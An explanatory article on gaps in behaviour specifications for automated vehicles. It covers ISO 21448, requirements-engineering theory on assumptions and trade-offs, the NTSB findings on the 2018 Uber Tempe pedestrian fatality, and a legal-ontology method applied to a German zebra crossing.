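# Specification insufficiencies in behaviour requirements for automated vehicles: unstated assumptions, design trade-offs and safety

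## What a behaviour requirement is and how it can fall short

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that carries out the whole driving task under stated conditions, without a human driver supervising. The engineering society SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and an ADS belongs to Level 3, 4 or 5. At Level 3, a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system handles its own failures but operates only within limited conditions, and a Level 5 system does not have those limits. Up to Level 2, a human driver watches the road and compensates for whatever the engineers left out. An ADS has no such driver, so its developers must specify in advance how the vehicle should behave in traffic.

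Each such statement is a behaviour requirement. It defines what the vehicle shall do under given conditions, regardless of the technology used to do it. For example, "the vehicle shall stop for a pedestrian on a marked crossing" is a behaviour requirement. A behaviour specification is the consistent set of these requirements for one vehicle and its operating conditions.

A vehicle can meet its specification and still hurt someone if the specification itself has a gap or error, known as a specification insufficiency. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) argues that every behaviour specification involves assumptions and trade-offs, and that both can introduce insufficiencies. An assumption is a statement about the world, other road users or the system that must be true for the requirement to ensure safety.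 A trade-off is a decision to accept less of one aim, such as progress, for more of another, such as caution.

### From vague needs to written requirements

The broadest condition on any behaviour requirement is the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the road, weather, traffic and time of day for which the developers designed the system. In its safety standard ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) adds that "designed" here means "specified". The ODD is therefore part of the specification and can have gaps like any other part. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that older safety practice often left enforcement of the ODD to human judgement, as when a pilot declines to fly into extreme weather. An ADS has to keep itself inside its ODD, and it needs an acceptably safe response when a sudden change in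 conditions takes it outside.

Developers use scenarios to describe how events unfold in traffic within the ODD. A scenario begins with a scene, which is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and continues with the actions of those involved. A manoeuvre, such as stopping or changing lane, takes a vehicle from one scene to the next. Often several manoeuvres are possible, and the behaviour specification defines which of them the vehicle may perform under which conditions.

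These requirements come from stakeholder needs, meaning what passengers, other road users, lawmakers or operators expect of the vehicle. Such needs are often vague. Most people want a driver to do something like "drive safely and don't hold people up", but no engineer could test a vehicle against that. Salem and colleagues describe two steps from needs to a specification. Developers first collect the needs and turn them into precise requirements, then settle the conflicts between them, which tend to stay hidden until someone fixes a scenario. For instance, passengers and pedestrians could agree that the vehicle should "drive safely", yet at a pedestrian crossing passengers might expect it to stop only if a collision is imminent, while a pedestrian might expect it to slow down early, out of respect for the right of way. Legislation is one of the main sources of needs, and it also requires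 interpretation, as the same group show with a zebra crossing under German traffic law.

### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

ISO 26262, the car industry's established safety standard, instead addresses malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or a departure from the design intent, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Koopman and Widen observe that this approach "implicitly assumes" that a system which perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. ISO makes the same point in the introduction to ISO 21448. The assumption did little harm while a human driver could always overrule the machine. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Management Core* that, for driver assistance, the human driver's abilities served as a stand-in for the accepted level of risk, but an ADS has no such reference.

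ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO 26262 leaves out. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", which ISO divides into two types.

- An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. One of ISO's examples is an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete rule for following distance lets the car run too close to the one in front. Another is an unusual road sign that the system cannot handle because nobody put it in the specification.
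- A *performance insufficiency* is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a sensor's short range, slow computation or weak actuation.

Neither causes harm without a triggering condition, a circumstance in a scenario that sets off the hazardous reaction. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the classifier's low accuracy, which existed before the incident. The triggering condition is the set of circumstances that led to the mistake on that stretch of road. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists glare, weather and unusual road users among the typical triggers. Because a trigger may be rare, an insufficiency can go unnoticed in a vehicle for a very long time.

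The three causes can produce the same event. Suppose a driverless car hits an object lying in its lane. If a loose connector cut off the camera, the cause is a malfunction. If the camera worked as built but could not pick out a grey object on grey asphalt, the cause is a performance insufficiency. If the system detected the object correctly, classed it as small debris and drove on because the specification required it to drive over small debris, the cause is a specification insufficiency. It follows from the definitions that one test for a specification insufficiency is whether the harm would still have happened if every part had done exactly what the documents required.

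The test is not always conclusive. ISO's use of "specification" includes the requirements that developers derive for individual components, so if a camera's range is too short, the cause may be a technical limit or a poor requirement that the camera meets. A crash can also have several causes. ISO calls an insufficiency "multiple-point" if it leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with insufficiencies elsewhere in the system. Outsiders can rarely read the specification, so they have to infer it from what the vehicle did and what the developer changed afterwards, which is weaker evidence.

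### The cycle in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 describes development as an iterative process. Developers specify the function and design the system. They identify hazards and set an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is tolerable. In one of ISO's examples, they derive this criterion from traffic statistics and express it as one accident per a given number of kilometres. They then search for potential insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them. If the system responds unacceptably to such a condition, they improve the design, restrict the function or arrange for a human to take over. They update the specification to reflect the change and repeat the search.

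When the responses look acceptable, the team verifies and validates the system using methods that include technical reviews, simulation, deliberate injection of potential triggers and long-term driving. The release decision follows, and developers commonly support it with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. After release, developers monitor the fleet. ISO added the clause on this phase only in the 2022 edition, which also extended the standard to all levels of automation. ISO's catalogue page for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) now lists that edition as due for revision.

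The loop is based on a division of all scenarios into four groups, according to whether the developers know of them and whether the vehicle would behave hazardously in them. Searching and testing turn unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, and modifying the function then makes those safe. The unknown hazardous group matters most for specification because it includes the hazards that result from unnoticed false assumptions. If the people who write the test scenarios share the assumptions of the people who wrote the requirements, the vehicle can pass every test without this group shrinking.

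According to Koopman and Widen, developers continue this reduction until no unreasonable risk remains, and the standard assumes they can make their specifications complete enough to reach that point before deployment. The threshold is also unsettled. Under the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, and Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues found no agreed figure for a reasonable level of risk from an ADS.

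ISO 21448 requires developers to find insufficiencies of specification, but, as Salem and colleagues emphasise, it does not define how they should specify behaviour. The 2021 draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, already contained an annex with guidance on specifying a driving policy, ISO's term for the strategy and rules that define acceptable actions of the vehicle. But the annex is informative, so developers do not have to follow it. They can therefore comply with the standard and write the behaviour specification in almost any form, including forms in which its assumptions are very hard to find.

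### Why a correct requirement can still fail

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with working out what a system is supposed to achieve, has a compact way to show what an assumption does. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed it in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). In symbols:

**K, S ⊢ R**

R is the requirement, a condition that people want to hold in the world. S is the specification, which describes what the machine must do in terms of things it can sense and control. K is domain knowledge, meaning statements about how the world is, with or without the machine. The sign ⊢ means "entails", so if K and S are both true, R must be true. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that takes its definitions from the 1997 paper, calls K both "domain knowledge" and "domain assumption". Both names fit, because the logic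 is the same whether the engineers know K to be true or only believe it.

Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, illustrates the formula with an automatic handbrake. Slightly simplified, the argument for it runs:

- **R:** the handbrake releases when, and only when, the driver wants to drive off.
- **S:** the controller sets the brake command to "off" when, and only when, the engine-speed signal reads "up".
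- **K:** the signal reads "up" exactly when engine speed rises; the brake releases exactly when the command is "off"; engine speed rises exactly when someone presses the accelerator; and the driver presses the accelerator exactly when he or she wants to drive off.

K and S together imply R. Suppose, though, that the driver is sitting in the parked car on a hot day with the engine running, and the air conditioning starts. This raises the engine speed, although nobody has touched the accelerator. The signal reads "up" and the controller sets the command to "off", as S requires. R fails because the third statement in K is false in this situation. The brake releases while the driver wants to stay parked, and on a slope the car would roll. No component has malfunctioned, and the controller would pass a test against S.

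The repair has to start from K. Van Lamsweerde suggests either changing the rule to exclude a rise in engine speed caused by the air conditioning, or using a different cue, such as a button. He also recalls an accident that Jackson liked to cite, in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. Its braking logic may have relied on the unstated assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, which is false when the runway is covered by a film of water.

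The people who build the machine are badly placed to catch such errors. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as a restricted form of requirement that gives the implementer enough information to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". Programmers therefore don't need to study air conditioning to program a handbrake, but they also no longer see K when they start building.

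Some statements in K are less certain than others. Van Lamsweerde separates natural laws, which always hold, from two kinds of assumption. Hypotheses describe how things usually are ("handbrakes are never used below −50°"), while expectations describe what people or other components will do, which the machine cannot enforce. Assumptions about traffic are largely expectations, such as that drivers stop at red and that pedestrians look before they step out. For any doubtful statement, he recommends obstacle analysis. The engineer negates the statement, looks for circumstances that would make the negation true, and breaks these down until experts can judge how likely and how serious each one is. For example, asking how "engine speed rises although nobody has pressed the accelerator" could be true quickly identifies the air conditioner as a possible cause. The method works only on statements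 that somebody has written down or can at least uncover.

For automated driving, the machine in the formula is the whole vehicle, and R is a safety aim such as "pedestrians get across unharmed". A behaviour requirement, despite its name, then corresponds to S. If the machine is instead defined as the software alone, the accuracy of the sensors becomes part of K, as it did with the engine-speed signal above. A performance insufficiency of a sensor is then also a false assumption in the specification of the software. This is one reason why engineers can disagree in good faith about which kind of insufficiency caused a crash.

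### Trade-offs, and how both kinds of decision get lost

An assumption can be false, whereas a trade-off makes no claim about the world and can only be a poor choice or one that the people affected would not have accepted. The difference matters in practice because, in van Lamsweerde's account, people can negotiate or weaken a statement about what should happen but not a statement about what is the case. More data may settle a dispute over an assumption, but a dispute over a trade-off also needs someone with the authority to decide whose interests come first.

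One requirement often contains both a trade-off and an unstated assumption. For example, the rule that a robotaxi shall stop where it is when it cannot handle a situation safely gives up progress for a lower risk of a crash, and it assumes that a stationary vehicle endangers nobody. Koopman and Widen report that emergency services in San Francisco counted at least 55 cases, later 74, of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that some robotaxis had immobilised themselves to avoid a crash. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents harmed anyone. Still, a car that blocks a fire engine transfers risk to whoever is waiting for it, and a developer who weighed only the passengers' delay against the chance of a collision would have left that person out.

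Assumptions typically go unrecorded when engineers turn words into numbers or logic. Traffic rules are deliberately vague, so translating one directly into a mathematical expression requires someone to decide what "near" or "in good time" means. Salem and colleagues criticise this practice because the decisions become part of the formula with no record of where they came from. A trade-off can go unrecorded even more easily. For example, a team might adjust the speed at which its vehicle approaches crossings until the test passengers stop complaining. The specification would then contain only the resulting speed, and no document would mention that this value settled a conflict between passengers and pedestrians.

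ISO 21448 has places to record both assumptions and trade-offs. The description of a use case, which groups related scenarios, can include "assumptions on the environment and human operation". A scenario can include values, and ISO's example is a trade-off that puts the safety of pedestrians before the avoidance of financial damage. Both definitions use the word "can", so neither requires this information.

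### The semantic gap

Developers cannot write down everything they intend, so better record-keeping would not solve the whole problem. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the distance between intended and specified functionality, and credits the term to earlier work by Carl Bergenhem and others. The intentions are implicit, ambiguous and wider in range than the explicit specification from which engineers build the system. The semantic gap is broader than a specification insufficiency, because much of what a specification omits will never matter. An omission becomes an insufficiency in ISO's sense when some triggering condition can turn it into hazardous behaviour.

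Burton and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system and the transfer of decisions from the human to the machine. The environment is especially complex and changeable in cities, where people may also alter their behaviour once automated vehicles are common. The transfer of decisions bears most directly on behaviour requirements. People are good at pursuing goals that nobody has fully defined; *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London, where the driver "fills in" the details on the way. Without a driver to do this, the specification has to cover what the vehicle should do in all situations, including those in which no completely safe option remains.

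Developers can avoid writing a rule for recognising pedestrians by training a machine learning model on examples, but they then have to show that the learned behaviour matches what they meant. Burton and colleagues warn that a model might rate an object as 83 per cent likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame, then as 26 per cent likely to be a pedestrian and 67 per cent likely to be a road sign in the next, even though the two frames look the same to a human.

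Developers can narrow the gap by confining the vehicle to conditions whose risks they understand, such as mapped districts or certain stretches of motorway in fair weather. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a trade-off, because it makes the vehicle less useful. The restriction also relies on new assumptions, for instance that the map is up to date.

The sources disagree on whether developers can close the gap before release. By Koopman and Widen's reading, ISO 21448 presumes a specification complete enough to make the risk acceptable at deployment. Burton and colleagues consider a complete specification of an open environment "very difficult, if not impossible". The two positions are compatible in theory, because a specification can be complete enough without being complete. But developers would have to be able to tell when it is complete enough, and they cannot count the scenarios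 that nobody has thought of. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers should document their assumptions about the operating context, then check and update them while the vehicles are on the road. If evidence from the field contradicts an assumption and shows that developers have underestimated the risk, they must re-evaluate the system and, in severe cases, ground the fleet until they have fixed it.

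## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own ADS, which was still in development. Uber was aiming for Level 4 driving on mapped routes, but during tests an employee known as the vehicle operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

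The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's data and questioned Uber about the design. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) therefore describes both what the car did and the rules it was following, which outsiders rarely see.

### The last six seconds

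The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car was doing about 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. She was walking from the car's left to its right. After that, the car classified her using its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response of the car |
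|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
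| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Declares an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, having slowed a little, mostly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The odd sequence of predictions resulted from how the ADS calculated them. It combined a goal typical of each object's class with the object's previous positions. It normally assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the ADS discarded the object's previous positions. Although it detected Herzberg for more than five seconds, it repeatedly discarded the evidence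 that she was moving sideways.

### A pedestrian with no reason to cross

The ADS never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian. If it had, it still would not have given her the goal of crossing the road, because Uber had provided no such goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In terms of Zave and Jackson's formula, the design was safe only if a statement about the world was true, something like "people cross the road at crosswalks".

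The missing crossing goal for pedestrians was harmful in combination with the unstable classification and the discarded positions. The ADS could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed and direction, as long as it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. A crossing goal for pedestrians would not have helped while the ADS classified Herzberg as a vehicle. The ADS also assumed that anything in a traffic lane is travelling along it. This broader assumption, which is false for anyone wheeling a bicycle across a road, did more damage that night.

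Uber knew before the crash that people jaywalk. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies that simulated them. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. In a statement attached to the final report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that over 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections, away from crosswalks. Arizona law required Herzberg to give way there, but such a law is poor evidence of how pedestrians will behave. If anyone had written down the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, van Lamsweerde's obstacle analysis, which starts by negating each assumption, would have identified this case at once.

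### One second without braking

The second flaw lies in what the ADS did once it had recognised the danger. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a lurch. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, sets out what followed:

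1. For one second, the ADS suppressed its planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It gave the operator no alert at this point.
2. If the danger remained and braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the ADS braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the ADS sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

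In Tempe, the emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact. One second later, the collision still could not be avoided within Uber's limits, so the third rule applied.

Those limits were well below what the car could do. In police tests on that stretch of road, it braked at an average of 0.92 g. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, partly because a slower car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

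Removing the one-second wait alone would have achieved much less. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. With jerk capped at 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², so the car would still have reached that point at more than 30 mph. With the cap of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have reached it at a little over 20 mph. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the cap on jerk mattered about as much as the wait. Both came from the same decision to accept weaker emergency braking in return for fewer needless stops.

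### False alarms against missed hazards

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because it was worried about false alarms, in which the ADS detects a nonexistent danger and makes an extreme manoeuvre. This concern was reasonable. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018 and heard that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for obstacles and stopped, although Uber denied this. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed a needless stop.

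An internal email quoted by Business Insider gave safety as the reason for the engineers' decision. Hard braking could surprise inattentive drivers nearby, so "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". Comfort may also have been a reason. Two days earlier, a product document had asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a planned demonstration. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary, observes that people watching a demo will forgive a car for one silly stop but not for three. The timing suggests a link, but nobody has shown that the document led to the decision.

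Any system that brakes on uncertain evidence faces this trade-off. Requiring stronger evidence makes it less likely to stop for shadows but more likely to brake too late. Real emergencies are rare, so even a good detector can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose an ADS classifies 1,000 situations as emergencies, of which 990 are false alarms and 10 involve a person in the road. One in 100 needless hard stops causes a rear-end collision. Immediate braking saves all ten people. Waiting one second before braking lets the system rule out every false alarm, but then only the operator can save the ten people. Suppose also that the developers consider one struck pedestrian as bad as 20 rear-end collisions.

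| Policy | Rear-end collisions | People struck | Total harm, in rear-end collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Wait, and the operator misses 1% of real hazards | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Wait, and the operator misses 34% of real hazards | 0 | 3.4 | 68 |

If the developers equate a struck pedestrian with 20 rear-end collisions, waiting is five times better than braking at once when the operator is nearly perfect, but about seven times worse when the operator is poor. The two options break even when the operator misses about 5 per cent of hazards. If the developers equate a struck pedestrian with 200 rear-end collisions, they break even at about 0.5 per cent. Choosing between 20 and 200 is a value judgement, but Uber could have measured how often the operator missed hazards.

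### The operator who was supposed to be watching

According to the NTSB, Uber based its strategy on the assumption that an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take control in time. This was probably true, since the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react. But the ADS gave no warning when it began to suppress braking, and in Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, so the operator had to be watching the road already.

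She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. This is the source of the 34 per cent above, although someone who looks away for a third of the time will not necessarily miss a third of the hazards. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it.

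Her conduct broke Uber's rules, but it was also a foreseeable way for the assumption to fail. Research on automation in aviation and industry has found that people are very poor at monitoring a machine for failures, and get worse as the failures become rarer. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber itself had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked the videos from its in-car cameras.

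Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. That November, the email about suppressing emergency actions went out, and Uber began to rely more on the operator shortly after removing the colleague who might have kept her alert. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) says the operator believed an automatic braking system was active when Uber had in fact disabled it. If so, she was relying on the car for braking that Uber had left to her. The NTSB, however, found that she understood how the ADS worked and ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor.

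### What the other causes explain

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as *What's my role?* (2024) recounts, and the operator was the only person to face charges. Her inattention explains why the last safeguard failed, but not why the car needed that safeguard when it had detected a person 5.6 seconds before the crash.

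The unstable classification explains most of the lost time. On its own, it was a performance insufficiency, since the software could not reliably classify what it detected. But the rule that discarded an object's previous positions after each reclassification was a design decision, and it turned a common technical weakness into a loss of vital information. The ADS did not need to classify Herzberg correctly to calculate that she was moving towards its lane.

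Weak safety management explains why nobody at Uber connected these facts. The group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had taken on the safety manager's role without experience in safety management. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, warned in an email that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to Fortune (2018). He added that operators were having to take control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

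The NTSB's findings support attributing the car's behaviour to an "insufficiency of specification", although the NTSB did not use that term. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure, and it withheld braking "in accordance with its design". The operator did not follow her instructions. If she had, Herzberg would probably have survived, but the flaws in the specification would have stayed in the fleet. This fits ISO's concept of a multiple-point insufficiency.

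The NTSB considered momentary suppression potentially reasonable in a developmental system, depending on what other safeguards exist. This partly supports the view that Uber's specification as a whole was adequate and the operator failed to follow it, since Uber knew its prototype was limited and had specified a human to cover for it. But Uber had removed two other safeguards, the Volvo's emergency braking and the second operator, and had barely supervised the remaining operator.

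### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed both the assumption and the trade-off. The ADS could now predict that a pedestrian would cross the road anywhere, and it kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object. Uber had phased out the one-second suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking even when that could only make a crash less severe. It moved its own radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Two employees rode in each car again, and a camera system sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

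When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the ADS classed Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the new rules would have prevented this crash, although the software included other improvements and Uber ran the simulation itself. It is weaker evidence that they would prevent crashes Uber had not studied.

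Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased since it stopped suppressing braking. However, it collected this evidence at 25 mph or less, whereas the old rule applied at up to 45 mph. An ADS has more time at lower speeds to check what it has detected before it must brake hard, so the original trade-off may still have been necessary at higher speeds.

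## A pedestrian beside a German zebra crossing: tracing requirements back to the law

After the Tempe crash, it took a federal investigation to establish what Uber had assumed about pedestrians. Salem and colleagues propose a method, the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, for writing down such assumptions while developers are still working on the requirements. They tried it on a car approaching a zebra crossing in Germany. Their first set of rules contained no contradictions, yet in one of the two test scenarios it led the car to hit a pedestrian.

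Developers carry out the analysis before they design the system. It produces a reference for engineers and lawyers, not software that drives the car. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Salem, Haber and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier version of the analysis with slightly different rules and scenarios.

### Norm behaviour and target behaviour

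The method starts by distinguishing *norm behaviour*, which is what legal, social and ethical needs require of a road user across all scenarios, from *target behaviour*, which is what that road user must do in one particular scenario. Norm behaviour may contain conflicts, which developers resolve when they specify the target behaviour.

The 2022 paper gives the example of a solid line on the road, which drivers generally must not cross. Suppose something blocks the car's lane while the neighbouring lane is free. Developers might decide that the car shall cross the line, and justify this with the provision on necessity in Germany's law on regulatory offences. A court could later disagree. If the developers have recorded the norm, the scenario and their reasons, anyone who doubts the decision can see exactly what to challenge without first having to guess where the rule came from.

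### Reading the law as a lawyer would

In the first step, developers choose their "knowledge sources". These include texts that contain the norms, such as a traffic code, and texts that explain how to interpret them, such as legal commentaries and court decisions. For the zebra crossing, Salem and colleagues used section 26 of the German road traffic regulation (StVO) and its accompanying administrative guideline. The law is an obvious place to start because type approval in the European Union depends on compliance with local traffic rules.

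Section 26 obliges drivers to let a pedestrian cross if the pedestrian *erkennbar* wants to use the crossing. The word literally means "recognisably", although the 2024 paper translates it as "foreseeably". The difference could matter because a driver may foresee that a child chasing a ball will cross the road even though the child has not yet shown any intention of doing so.

German lawyers typically assess a case in four stages, and the method borrows them:

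1. **Premise.** The lawyer formulates the question. Here it is which duties section 26 imposes on the driver in the two scenarios. A lawyer would normally ask a yes-or-no question, but an open one suits developers better because they want to find out which facts matter.
2. **Definition.** The lawyer collects the relevant norms and the facts on which they depend. The driver must give way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a crossing. Zebra stripes on the road (sign 293) mark the crossing, and a blue sign (sign 350) also indicates it.
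3. **Subsumption.** The lawyer applies the definition to the case. The stripes and the blue sign are there, so this is a pedestrian crossing. A pedestrian is near it, which the group takes as a sign that he or she wants to cross.
4. **Result.** The lawyer answers the question. The driver must approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary.

The third stage contains the example's key assumption. Section 26 does not define what makes an intention recognisable, so somebody has to choose a criterion. Salem and colleagues consider "near the crossing" sensible for their two scenarios, but expect that developers would have to revisit it in a larger project. They also assume that the crossing is in a built-up area, since German law requires this for a valid crossing.

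The group writes out the reasoning so that, if the car behaves wrongly, people can trace the behaviour to an assumption and contest it. Writing out the reasoning does not make it legally sound. The group does not claim that the method guarantees compliance, and it acknowledges that German jurisprudence does not generally accept the formalisation of law.

### From sentences to rules

The second step turns the legal analysis into a form that a computer can process. It uses an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain, such as vehicles, lanes and roads, and the relations between them. If a vehicle is in a lane and the lane is part of a road, a person can see that the vehicle is on the road, but a computer needs an explicit rule to draw that conclusion.

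The method uses two ontologies. The first describes the world in layers, including the road, the signs and markings, and the moving people and vehicles. The second describes behaviour. It contains the possible manoeuvres, the facts that determine which one the car must perform, and the legal sources that justify the choice. A grid of twelve zones around the car connects the two. Developers state which zone the pedestrian is in, such as the one ahead and to the right, instead of giving coordinates.

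The developers then write rules that lead from the scene to a manoeuvre. In plain words, the four published rules are:

1. If there are zebra stripes in a certain zone ahead of the car, the car has detected the marking of a crossing.
2. If the car has detected both the marking and the blue sign, and is near the crossing, there is a valid pedestrian crossing.
3. If there is a valid pedestrian crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
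4. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car shall stay in its lane and stop.

Setting the rules out this way makes them easier to compare with the law. Rule 2, for instance, appears to be stricter than its source. It requires both the stripes and the blue sign, but in Salem and colleagues' summary of the guideline, the stripes are obligatory and the sign is an additional indication. If a parked lorry hid the sign, the car would find no valid crossing, and rules 3 and 4 would not apply to the person waiting there. Neither scenario tests this case.

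The last component is a reasoner, a program that works out everything that follows from the ontologies and rules. It operates under the *open-world assumption*, so it treats a statement nobody has entered as unknown rather than false. For example, Section 26 also protects wheelchair users, but the rules mention only pedestrians. If nobody has classed a wheelchair user as a pedestrian in the ontology, the reasoner will reach no conclusion about her, and so will not conclude that she wants to stay on the pavement.

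Salem and colleagues think this suits the developers' situation, since developers cannot list every condition that might matter either. But a moving car has to act even when the answer is unknown. If it drives on whenever no rule requires it to stop, "unknown" has the same effect as "no". The specification therefore needs to cover cases where the reasoner finds no answer, and the group suggests using safety analyses to find them.

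### Two pedestrians, one set of rules

In both scenarios, the car approaches a T-junction with a zebra crossing. In scenario A, a pedestrian is about to walk straight onto the stripes. In scenario B, the pedestrian is on the pavement between the car and the crossing, and steps into the road there.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario B after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid crossing (rules 1 and 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
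| Pedestrian intends to cross (rule 3) | Yes | Not inferred | Yes |
| Manoeuvre | Stop | Continue at the desired speed | Stop |
| Outcome | Pedestrian crosses | Car hits pedestrian | Pedestrian crosses |

The collision in scenario B meets the test for a specification insufficiency, because it happens even if every part of the car does what the documents require. The triggering condition is the pedestrian's position a little before the crossing.

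Under the legal analysis, the pedestrian is near the crossing in both scenarios, and the driver has the same duty in both. But the ontology defines "near" by zones, and in scenario B the pedestrian is in a zone that does not count as near. The assumption that people near a crossing want to cross was true of this pedestrian. The harm resulted from a further decision about where "near" ends, which is easy to mistake for a technical detail. The 2022 paper therefore advises developers to compare the reasoner's conclusions with those of the legal analysis and to change the rules if the two sets of conclusions differ.

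The group repaired rule 3 so that it no longer depends on the pedestrian's exact location. They found support for this in German court decisions, some of which allowed pedestrians to cross without using the stripes. The car now stops in both scenarios, but it also stops for every pedestrian who stands on the pavement close to a crossing, which would include people waiting for a bus or chatting with a neighbour. Uber had made the opposite trade-off, accepting a greater risk to pedestrians in return for fewer needless stops.

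Salem and colleagues suggest adding the pedestrian's posture as a condition in later versions. This could reduce needless stops, but it would also introduce a new assumption, perhaps that people who want to cross turn towards the road. A person looking at a phone might step off the kerb without turning.

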